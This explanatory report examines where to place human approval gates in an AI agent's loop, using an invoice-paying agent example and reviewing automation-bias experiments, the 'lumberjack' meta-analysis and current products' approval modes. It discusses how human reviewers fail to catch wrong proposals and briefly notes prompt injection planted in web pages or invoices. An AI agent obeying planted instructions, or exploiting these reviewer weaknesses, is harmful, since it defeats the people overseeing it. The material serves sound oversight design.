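# Where to place human approval in an AI agent's decision cycle

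## The agent's decision cycle and the points where a person can approve

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that carries out a task by acting in an environment such as a file system, a web browser or a company's bank account. Many agents stop at certain points, called approval gates, and cannot continue until a person approves. Whoever builds or runs the agent has to decide where to put these gates. A gate can come after the agent has gathered information but before it has acted, just before each action, or at the end of the task. A later gate gives the reviewer more to inspect, but by then some of the agent's actions may be impossible to undo. Every gate also takes up a reviewer's attention.

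The vocabulary for deciding where to place human approval is older than language models. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and specifically from research on which parts of a job to automate and how much control a person should keep over each part.

### The loop

An agent acts through tools, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes as the software that lets it carry out actions and modify its environment. A tool may fetch a web page, run a command on a computer or send a payment.

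*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model, called the harness, puts the user's request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final message. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

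The model can access a file or a bank account only by writing a request for a tool call, which the harness then carries out. An approval gate is possible because the harness can first show the request to a person and wait for their decision.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build these systems, divides the same cycle into five steps: perceive, retrieve, plan, act and observe. It also describes designs in which one agent plans and others execute the steps. Most commercial harnesses cap the number of steps, the cost and the running time. These caps stop an agent without anyone judging its work, so they are not approval gates.

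Consider an agent that pays a company's suppliers. On Thursday a clerk in the accounts department asks it to pay whatever falls due this week. The agent lists the contents of the invoice mailbox, opens the forty invoices it finds there and looks up each one in the company's purchasing and payment records. It works out that twelve are due, decides how much to pay and into which accounts, sends twelve payments through the bank's interface and writes the clerk a summary. This takes 93 tool calls, 81 of which only gather information. Suppose two of the twelve payments are wrong. One invoice is a second copy of a bill the company paid last month. Another gives a new bank account number that came from a fraudster.

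### Stages and levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. The invoice agent acquires information when it opens the mailbox and looks up records, and analyses it when it works out that twelve invoices are due. It selects an action when it requests a tool call to pay a certain sum into a certain account. The harness implements the action by running that call, which moves the money.

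Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, independently of the others. Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, likewise distinguishes the type of automation, meaning the part of human information processing that the machine supports, from its level, meaning how control over that part is divided between person and machine.

The best-known scale of levels, which is older than the four stages, comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on operating underwater vehicles from a distance. It has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead. At levels 7 to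 9 it acts first and informs the person afterwards, always at level 7, on request at level 8, and only when its own program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken these descriptions more seriously than expected. The exact number of levels matters little.

At an approval gate, which is level 5, the machine proposes an action and takes it only if the person agrees. At level 6, silence counts as approval, so a payment would go through while the clerk was out at lunch, whereas at level 5 it would wait. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, follows the stricter rule when a script runs it in its manual setting with nobody at the keyboard. It denies any call that needs approval, unless the user has set up a rule or a program to approve it.

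Any stage can have the same approval gate. With a gate on acquisition, the invoice agent would ask before opening the mailbox. With a gate on analysis, it would submit its list of twelve due invoices and wait for approval before deciding what to do with them.

Researchers compare whole systems by combining stage and level into a degree of automation, which rises as the machine takes over later stages and as it does more within a stage. An agent that reads, sorts and pays ranks above one that only reads and sorts. Some comparisons are unclear, such as whether fully automatic analysis outranks one tentative suggestion about what to do. But the ranking is good enough to show that a gate lowers the level at one stage and leaves the other stages unchanged.

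A clerk who approves payments one at a time still depends on an agent that read and interpreted forty invoices alone. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes people's work as well as reducing it. The clerk used to know the invoices from handling them, and now has to judge payments without that knowledge. The clerk may have lost situation awareness, which is knowing what is going on in the task, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

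### Where the stages fit an agent loosely

The four stages from information to action apply both to each cycle and to the whole job. The invoice agent goes through 93 cycles, and in each one it selects and implements a small action. "A gate on action selection" could therefore mean approving one payment or approving the decision to make all twelve.

Acquiring information also overlaps with acting, because a search is itself a tool call. The tool list that Bolin reproduces includes web search, the shell (which runs commands) and a tool for updating the agent's own plan. The shell can both read and delete files. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex, warns that reading web content can lead the agent to follow instructions planted there by an outsider, which developers call prompt injection. An invoice from a stranger could also contain such instructions.

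A rule that stopped the agent before every tool call would therefore interrupt the clerk 81 times for reading and 12 times for paying. One Codex setting avoids this by sorting calls by their effects. It automatically runs read operations that OpenAI knows to be safe and requires the user to approve commands that can change something. This roughly restores the distinction between the first stage and the last, but the user has to trust the list of safe operations.

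Analysis and selection are harder to separate. In Bolin's worked example, the model produces its reasoning and the resulting tool call in response to a single query. By the time the clerk can see that the agent has classed an invoice as due, the agent may already have requested payment. There is a gate between the two steps only if a designer has the agent write up its findings and stop.

### Five places for a sign-off

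On the invoice run there are five places where the clerk could sign off.

| Place | What the clerk looks at | What a "no" still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | The twelve invoices that the agent has classed as due, with its reasons | Every payment, and any decision based on a wrong reading |
| Plan (plan approval) | The intended steps: whom to pay, how much, in what order | Every payment |
| Single action (action approval) | One payee, one account number, one amount, just before the transfer | That payment |
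| Part-way state (checkpoint) | The bank balance and the records after six payments | The remaining six |
| Finished work | All twelve payments and the agent's summary | Nothing, unless the bank is still holding the money |

How easily a clerk can notice each error depends on where approval happens. A clerk who remembers last month's bills can most easily spot the duplicate on a list of findings, where it appears next to the date and the supplier's name. A request to approve a single payment may give no hint of the duplicate. That request shows the full fraudulent account number, but the number looks like any other unless somebody compares it with the old one. Whether the clerk can stop an error at a gate therefore depends on what the screen shows.

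Approving a plan before the agent starts can mean before it reads anything or before it acts on what it has read. If an agent that pays invoices has to submit its plan before opening any of them, the plan can hardly contain more than "find what is due and pay it". If it may read them first, the plan can name suppliers and amounts, but the clerk is then approving the agent's analysis as well as its intentions, perhaps without noticing. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent first reads files and runs commands to explore, then writes a plan. It normally cannot edit the user's source code until the user approves the plan.

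Approval can come after the work is finished only if a later step depends on it. Programmers use pull requests, which are proposals to merge a finished set of changes into a shared body of code. Nobody else's copy changes until someone accepts the request. Payments have no such step built in, so a clerk who reviews twelve completed transfers is auditing them. To add an approval step at the end, the company could have the agent prepare a payment file that the bank holds until the clerk releases it, which would replace twelve consequential actions with one.

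Zhou and colleagues sort current practice into approval before execution, review after execution, and escalation. Under escalation, the agent runs freely until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence. Escalation is a rule about when to use a gate, and it can be applied at any of the places in the table. For example, the company might require action approval only for payments above a certain sum or to an account it has never used before.

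### Where current products ask

Most products ask the user to approve single actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, usually for one command or call at a time. Devin, a coding agent, asks once about the plan and again about the pull request. According to its May 2026 documentation, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks before editing files outside it or using the network. It always asks before a call to an outside application if that application labels the call as destructive. Claude Code lets the user choose when it asks. Manual mode stops before most edits, commands and network access, plan mode asks for approval of the plan, and a third mode lets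 file edits through for the user to review afterwards. A user can also combine approval points, because the prompt for approving a plan in Claude Code also offers the choice of approving each edit. Wang and colleagues' catalogue of what users get to approve includes commands, batches of operations, plans, file changes and requests for wider permissions, but not findings.

Human approval of individual actions is also becoming optional. Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe, but Claude Code has since made that statement out of date. In its auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. By late November 2026, Anthropic had made this mode the built-in default for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, so many users now have to switch on approval of individual actions themselves. Users can still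 write rules that force a prompt for particular actions. OpenAI offers a similar reviewer for Codex, but the user is the default reviewer.

Feng and colleagues use the word "approver" in a narrower sense. They define five levels of autonomy for AI agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver, at level 4, only when it cannot continue alone because it has hit a failure, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The approver can see the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for feedback on it. A collaborator, at level 2, can edit the plan directly, while a consultant, at level 3, requests changes and gets a new version. An observer has no approval gate, only an emergency off-switch. Someone who signs off on the invoice agent's plan would therefore be a consultant or a collaborator in this scheme, not an approver.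 The level numbers also don't match Sheridan and Verplank's, which describe who controls a given decision rather than the user's part in the whole job.

Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can still have to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. If they are right, better models alone will not settle where to put the approval gates. The company with the invoice agent could use one or more of the five places, but its clerk has perhaps half an hour on a Thursday for all of this. The clerk could use that time both to stop bad payments and to stay able to do the payment run by hand if the agent breaks down. Experiments suggest that staying able gets harder when the machine has been making the choices. The company's decision therefore depends on which place catches the most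 errors and gives the best chance of recovery for the attention it requires.

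## What experiments found when machines chose the action as well as informing the person

On the clerk's Thursday payment run, the agent can fail by proposing a payment the company does not owe, or by breaking down and leaving the clerk to pay the suppliers by hand. At an approval gate, the clerk mostly faces wrong proposals, which are hard to notice because they look like the right ones. A breakdown is usually obvious, and the difficulty is doing the work without the agent. Psychologists have run experiments on both failures, and have also measured routine performance, which is how well person and machine do together while the machine works properly. The same machine can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another, so a finding that automation hurts performance means little unless we know which one the researchers measured.

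Most of the experiments compare a machine that only informs people with one that also chooses an action for them. The step from the first to the second is called the critical boundary, a name that comes from a later analysis that pooled 18 experiments. In that analysis, the harmful effects of automation were most likely to appear at this step.

### Status displays and command displays

Crocoll and Coury (1990) made an early comparison, using a simulated air-defence task in which participants had to identify and engage targets. One aid gave status information about a target and the other recommended an identification, and neither was perfectly reliable. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reports that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information, which participants still had to turn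 into a decision.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, found much the same with pilots. Ice built up on either the wings or the tailplane of a simulated aircraft. The two conditions need largely opposite responses, and a pilot has little time to tell them apart. A status display showed where the ice was, and a command display also showed what to do about it. When the information was accurate, pilots handled the icing better with either display than with none. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than unaided pilots, especially with the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

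*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) attributes most of that loss to pilots who followed the display even though the aircraft motion they could feel contradicted it. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Their status display was the safer of the two, but it also stated a conclusion about where the ice was, and pilots would have been better off without the display when that conclusion was wrong.

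Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested a wider range of aids in a simulated battle. Participants used a map to pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. An information aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Of the three decision aids, one listed all the pairings in order of priority, another showed the best three, and the last showed only the best one. The researchers set the aids to be right either 80% or 60% of the time.

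Correct advice made decisions more accurate, and the benefit grew as the aid narrowed the choice from a ranked list to a single pairing. Reliable decision aids also made people considerably faster. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that when the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three decision aids but not with the information aid. According to Manzey and colleagues, it fell most when the aid recommended one specific choice.

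The mildest decision aid covered every possible pairing, as the information aid did, but also ranked them by priority. So the ranking alone seems to have been enough to mislead people when it was wrong, even with every alternative still on the screen. Designers who have an agent list several options to give the reviewer a real choice get less protection than they might expect if the agent also sorts the list.

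Wrong advice also did more harm at 80% reliability than at 60%, apparently because participants relied less on an aid they had seen fail often. An aid that is right four times in five can still be worth having if the benefit to four decisions outweighs the harm to the fifth. For example, a clerk who saves a minute on each of eleven valid payments has gained little if the twelfth goes to a fraudster.

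### Confirming a diagnosis and a repair

In these three experiments, people read the machine's output and then made the decision themselves. Manzey and colleagues tested an aid with an approval gate alongside two less automated aids. Their first experiment measured all three outcomes on the same people.

Fifty-six engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until one of nine faults, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor, set off an alarm. The operator then had to work out what was wrong, send the matching repair order, and control the affected part of the system by hand during the 60-second repair. As side tasks, the operator also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

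One group of 14 had no aid. The other three groups, also of 14, received the same automatic diagnosis. The first of these got only the diagnosis. The second also got a list of steps to take, which the operator carried out. For the third, the aid listed the steps and carried them out as soon as the operator confirmed, so the approval gate covered both the diagnosis and the plan.

Everyone worked by hand in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the middle three, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one for an extra fault at the end. The researchers had told participants that the aid was not perfect and warned them to check each diagnosis. To do so, participants had to click on the relevant gauges, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds, so the computer recorded what each person looked at.

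| Outcome | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and list of steps | Diagnosis, steps, and execution once confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right: average time from alarm to correct repair order | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Aid right: average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Aid wrong: participants who followed it | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Aid gone: control of oxygen by hand, compared with the first block | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

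When the aids were right, the three groups with aids sent the correct repair order almost every time, compared with 91% for the group without one. The third group also reported the largest drop in workload. As expected, it had an advantage in controlling oxygen, because the machine was doing the controlling. It also sent repair orders faster. All three groups with aids saw the same diagnosis, but the people who only had to confirm it accepted it about eight seconds sooner.

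Of the 42 aided participants, 18 accepted the machine's wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people without an aid identified the same fault correctly. The detection rate, meaning the share of harmful or wrong proposals that the reviewer stops, was therefore 57%. False rejections, in which a reviewer stops a good proposal, must have been rare, because the aided groups' repair orders had been almost perfect until then. In the three aided groups of 14, five, six and seven people accepted the wrong diagnosis, and these differences are far too small to be meaningful. There is no sign that letting the machine carry out repairs made people approve more errors, but groups of this size could easily hide a moderate difference.

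After the aid was removed, all three groups could still diagnose faults, faster than in the first block and without a significant change in accuracy. Manual control got worse only in the group whose machine had done it for them. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and they obtained a significant result by pooling the other two groups and comparing them with this one. They also note that skill loss normally develops over months or years, whereas their participants used the aid for two hours, so the experiment may understate it.

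If these results hold more widely, operators lose some practice when a machine carries out repairs, even if it does so only after a human approves them, but most of the risk of missing an error is already present once the machine supplies the diagnosis.

### When the machine stops altogether

The concern about lost practice goes back further. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, to help them make decisions in a navigation task. When the system failed and participants had to decide alone, they took longer, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

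According to Manzey and colleagues, the group with the greatest loss had a "consensual" expert system, which worked much like the confirm-and-execute aid in the life-support experiment. Giving consent had not kept those participants ready to take over. This matters for approval gates because people often defend them as a way to keep a person in the loop. The approver takes part in every decision, but only by judging what the agent has prepared, which may be poor practice for preparing a decision.

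Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of Automation Effects on Performance, Situation Awareness and Workload*, compared many ways of dividing a simulated control task between person and computer. People had particular trouble returning to manual work after using aids that carried out actions for them. This agrees with the life-support experiment, where operators who received recommended steps but carried them out by hand showed no measurable loss. In both experiments, the loss of recovery performance, meaning how well a person does the task by hand after the machine has failed, appeared later than the critical boundary, when the machine carried out the action as well as choosing it.

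Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found greater harm from automation failures. Their 36 participants played a space mission specialist steering a robotic arm to a target. One automated function recommended camera views and another helped control the arm's path, and the researchers varied the stage at which these functions supported the operator. Support at later stages improved performance and reduced workload as long as the automation worked, but performance suffered severely when it failed.

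In some runs of that study the path control failed, and in others a separate function for avoiding hazards did. If hazard avoidance fails without the operator noticing, the arm may hit something before anybody thinks of taking over. Li and colleagues therefore warn about failures that go unnoticed as well as failures that are hard to recover from, and they recommend automation at a medium stage. Their results are partly about noticing that something is wrong, as the clerk must at a gate, and partly about recovery. They are weaker evidence on wrong advice, because a bad proposal that somebody had to approve was not the central problem in either kind of run.

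*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) offers some evidence on whether an approval gate is better than no gate. Pilots did tracking, monitoring and targeting jobs at the same time, and only the targeting was automated. In the fully automated condition, the computer found the target, identified it and released the weapon. In the partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on the monitoring job than pilots whose targeting was fully automated.

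Having the final decision seems to have kept the pilots more alert to the rest of their work. But this result concerns routine performance, and faster responses on a neighbouring task do not show whether a pilot would have stopped the release if the computer had picked the wrong target.

### Why people miss wrong advice

Researchers have three main explanations for these losses, and the experiments support them unevenly.

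One explanation is that people remember and understand things better when they work them out themselves. Psychologists call this the generation effect. It is best known from word-list experiments, in which participants recall words they had to produce better than words they only read. Similarly, a clerk who works out that an invoice is due should understand that invoice better than a clerk who reads the agent's conclusion. Endsley and Kiris's results fit this explanation. They concluded that a shift from active to passive processing of information most likely caused the lower awareness.

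Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo explain the battle simulation in a similar way. Someone with an information aid still has to judge how good each option is, so an error in the aid has less influence on the final choice. Someone given a recommendation may also stop thinking of options that the machine left out. Both explanations are interpretations, and other mechanisms could have produced the same results. Neither account shows that participants remembered their own choices better than supplied ones, which is what the generation effect strictly means.

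The life-support experiment even gives some reason for doubt. Students who had received every diagnosis from a machine for two hours could diagnose faults by hand afterwards as well as before. This may be because they kept checking the machine's diagnoses. On average they opened about 93% of the gauges they needed to verify each one, and confirming that a valve is leaking takes much the same work as discovering the leak. If so, reviewers keep the skill of analysing proposals only if they really check them instead of just clicking "approve". The experiment was not designed to compare these two kinds of reviewer, so this remains a guess.

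Another explanation is that people look at less information when an answer is already on the screen. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's advice outweigh or replace other available evidence. Manzey and colleagues review two 2008 studies by Bahner and colleagues in which people used a similar diagnostic aid. In one, 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and in the other 75% did. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly, and few of the participants who had checked everything made the error.

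The 2012 experiment found a milder version of this. When a diagnosis took only two readings to verify, participants opened 97.6% of what they needed. The figure fell to 91.1% for the hardest faults, which also required them to try a control action and watch the effect. The shortfall on those faults was largest in the confirm-and-execute group, whose members never had to carry out control actions after sending the order. They usually read the gauges but often skipped the test action, which was the most laborious part of the check.

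But 11 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis in that experiment had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong, so skipped checks do not account for most of the errors. The people who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it went on at their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these participants had looked at the gauges without taking in what they showed, so they ran a second experiment. All 88 participants, who were engineering students, used the confirm-and-execute aid. As soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which gauges the participant had opened and what they had shown. Eleven people had accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped part of the check. The other five had looked at everything,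 but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right, when it had been much too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

The numbers are small, but they matter for the design of approval screens. Even if a log shows that the clerk opened the invoice, the old bank details and the payment history before approving, the clerk may not have compared them. Showing a reviewer the evidence also removes only one of the obstacles.

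The third explanation is complacency, which is reduced checking of a machine that has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Both life-support experiments met that condition, and so would a clerk who approves payments between phone calls. The battle simulation gives the clearest evidence that past success has an effect, since errors did more harm when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60%.

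The second life-support experiment directly tested whether a longer run of successes makes people more likely to miss an error, and found no increase. Half of the participants met the critical error after five correct diagnoses, and six of 44 missed it. The other half met it after 20, and five of 44 missed it. If trust built up by success were the main cause of missed errors, the second group should have missed it more often.

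Having already seen the machine fail did make a difference. Half of the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen one before. Among participants in the longer session, those who saw an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary gauges, and those who didn't opened 92.0%. The early-failure group's stated trust in the aid gradually recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking thoroughly, which is one reason to consider training reviewers with deliberate failures.

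So people may become complacent quickly and then stay at about that level, even as successes accumulate. But two hours of correct diagnoses is much shorter than the months of correct payments a clerk might see.

### Results that do not fit

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether a recommended action is more dangerous than a diagnosis. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots and the participants in the battle simulation did worst with wrong recommendations, whereas Manzey and colleagues found no difference between a wrong diagnosis alone and a wrong diagnosis with steps attached. Small groups of participants may fully explain the conflict, but the tasks also differed. In the life-support system, each fault has its own repair, so an operator who accepts the wrong diagnosis has in effect accepted the wrong action. The information aid in the battle simulation listed pairings and distances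 without drawing a conclusion, and it was the only aid whose errors did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

On this reading, the harm begins when the machine supplies a conclusion, and a recommended action is the conclusion that leaves the person the least to do. The critical boundary would then be less sharp than its name suggests. For example, an agent's list of twelve invoices headed "due for payment" belongs to the analysis stage, but it is also a conclusion, and a clerk could approve it as uncritically as a recommended payment.

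Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found no clear trade-off in air traffic control. Routine performance, workload, situation awareness and performance after a failure did not consistently rise or fall with the degree of automation. A single experiment with few participants can easily miss a real effect, so this result does not refute the other findings, but it does suggest that the effect is not large enough to appear in every task.

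Lorenz and colleagues (2002) are harder to discount because they used essentially the same life-support simulation as Manzey and colleagues. They compared an aid that gave a diagnosis and recommended actions with one that also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them. The veto system is more automated than an approval gate, yet its users performed better by hand after it broke down completely, and they had spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses while it was working.

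Manzey and colleagues caution that practice effects were strong and that the two groups worked under different time pressure, which makes the result hard to interpret. They also cite the paper somewhat inconsistently, as evidence for more automation in their introduction and as support for a medium degree of automation in their discussion.

But the veto system's users may have checked more because they were under less time pressure. The system always waited for a fixed interval before it acted, so they gained nothing by deciding early and could spend the time looking at gauges. With the confirm-and-execute aid, the repair began as soon as the operator agreed. Operators with an alarm on and oxygen drifting out of range had a good reason to agree quickly, and they did so about eight seconds sooner than everyone else. A clerk who cannot do other work until they answer the payment prompt has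 a similar reason to say yes.

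## How firm the trade-off is between routine gains and recovery

Experiments with 14 people in a group leave a lot to chance, and those on automation disagree about how much a person loses when the machine does more. A meta-analysis reduces the role of chance by combining the results of many studies. The best-known one in this field, from 2014, pooled 18 experiments, including those on icing displays, the simulated battle and the life-support system. It supports a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation helps person and machine do better together while the machine works, but leaves the person doing worse when it stops. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

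If the trade-off holds, each extra step the company hands to its invoice agent would save time on an ordinary Thursday but make it harder to cope on a Thursday when the agent is down. The idea of a critical boundary also comes from this meta-analysis, so the advice to put a gate before the agent starts choosing payments depends partly on how reliable its numbers are.

### How the meta-analysis combined the experiments

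Few of the original papers reported effect sizes that could be averaged, so the analysts used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and again by how well people performed. Two conditions counted as tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant. The analysts then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, for each experiment and averaged the results.

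Tau compares conditions two at a time. Suppose a researcher tests three versions of the invoice agent. The first only collects invoices and records, the second also works out which invoices are due, and the third also chooses the payments. Each clerk works with one version for a month, then does a payment run by hand. If clerks do significantly worse with every step up in automation, more automation goes with worse recovery in all three pairs of versions, and tau is −1. If they do better with every step, tau is +1.

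Now suppose that only the clerks with the third version do worse, and the other two groups tie. The formula that allows for ties is

$$\tau = \frac{B - W}{\sqrt{n_a \times n_p}}$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in which more automation goes with better performance, $W$ the number in which it goes with worse performance, $n_a$ the number of pairs that differ in automation, and $n_p$ the number that differ in performance. Here $B$ is 0, $W$ is 2, $n_a$ is 3 and $n_p$ is 2, so tau is −2/√6, or about −0.82. The life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues has this same value for recovery in the meta-analysis. That fits its result, since only the group whose machine carried out the repairs got worse at manual control.

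Tau doesn't measure the size of a difference. An experiment in which clerks needed an extra minute for the payment run would get the same value as one in which they could not finish it, as long as both differences were significant. An experiment with only two conditions can only score −1, 0 or +1. The averages below therefore show how consistently performance rose or fell with automation, but not how much a given step will impair recovery.

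| Measure | Experiments with data | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Recovery performance | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

The p-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if automation made no difference. The routine benefit is firm by that standard, and 12 of the 16 experiments found it, while three found no relationship and one found the reverse. The other three results are weaker. Recovery got worse with more automation in five of nine experiments. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four, and the p-value for its average is just above the usual threshold of .05. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

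The analysts saw no optimum in their data, although researchers before 2014 had often recommended a medium level of automation as the best compromise. Each increase in automation seemed to add some risk to recovery, and the analysts found no level below which the benefits came without that risk.

### The number behind the critical boundary

The analysts then picked out six experiments in which the machine only analysed information in some conditions and also chose an action in others. In these six, the average tau was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for recovery, compared with −.34 for recovery across all nine experiments. (The six routine values in the table of individual results average about +.74, but the difference does not affect the conclusion.) From the stronger recovery effect, the analysts concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a breakdown once the machine chooses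 the action.

But only two of the six experiments measured recovery: the life-support experiment, at −.816, and a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, at −1. Their mean is about −.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The best-known number for the critical boundary therefore comes from two experiments run by the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis.

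In the other seven experiments with recovery data, the average is only about −.17. Three values are clearly negative, three are at or near zero, and one, from Lorenz and colleagues, is positive at +.33. None of the seven experiments crossed the boundary, so the boundary idea predicts a weaker effect in them. But only two experiments did cross it, and anything else those two had in common could explain the difference equally well.

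The loss in the life-support experiment didn't occur at the critical boundary either. That boundary lies between the group that got only a diagnosis and the group that also got recommended steps. Neither group lost any manual control, so the value of −.816 reflects the later step from choosing an action to implementing it.

The recovery average also leaves out most of what matters at an approval gate. The analysts counted an experiment under recovery only if the automation failed completely and people had to do its task by hand. They could count following wrong advice without noticing as a sign of poor situation awareness. But they recorded no value for either recovery or situation awareness for three of the experiments with the clearest results on wrong advice (Crocoll and Coury's air-defence task, Sarter and Schroeder's icing displays, and the simulated battle). Those experiments are still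 evidence that a wrong recommendation does more damage than wrong information, but the −.90 doesn't add to that evidence.

### The objection from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning, who work with nuclear plant operators, doubt that the trade-off holds outside the laboratory. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four recruited military personnel for tasks that were at best close to their own work. The other two were Metzger and Parasuraman's, with air traffic controllers, and Sarter and Schroeder's, with airline pilots. Across the four experiments, the taus for routine performance were −.82, 0, 0 and +1. Only one experiment had a tau for recovery, and it was 0. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may be useful for simple tasks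 that a student can learn in a few hours.

The meta-analysts found no difference in results between students and others, but with only four non-student experiments, they had little chance of detecting one. The zeros that Jamieson and Skraaning cite also come from small samples. One of the two military studies tested six people in all, and the other had three people in each condition. Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 controllers, who tended to do better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .14). Scoring non-significant trends as ties will produce many zeros from samples this small.

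Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that the concept of levels may be at fault, and that more data would not fix it. In a large plant, many automatic devices run in different combinations, and nobody can say which combination is "more automated". They quote an aviation working group's report that several airlines adopted a fixed scale of automation levels but dropped it after some experience, because pilots switch the autopilot, the autothrottle and other functions on and off independently. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. A company that gives its agent separate permissions for reading email, editing records and sending payments would have the same difficulty ranking every combination.

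Their paper was a reply to David Kaber, who had worked with Endsley on some of the original experiments. By their account, Kaber admitted that the findings were inconsistent but defended the levels as handy and as the best that researchers could offer designers, and he called for more detailed models. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, gives levels a modest role, recommending them for a first sketch of who does what, followed by other methods. He recommends degree of automation for checking how people would cope with a failure. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified parts of it and elaborated others. The wider field was also divided over levels. According to Kaber's summary of the replies,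 Endsley thought them useful but wanted a model that covered more of the design, while Cummings saw no use for them beyond classifying systems.

### An experiment with licensed crews

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested eight licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room. A computerised procedure system guided the crews through tests of the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked once by hand and once with each of three increasing degrees of automation. In each scenario, one relief valve failed to close, which stopped the automation from continuing to its next step. The crew then had to find another way to shut off the flow.

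The crews handled the stuck valve about equally well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not fall as automation increased. Their situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores, a large effect for an experiment of this kind.

Three of the four people who replied had worked on the meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). The most important is that the valve had failed while the procedure system still worked. The lumberjack effect concerns people who lose their aid or get wrong advice from it. A more capable aid might well help if it keeps working properly when something else breaks.

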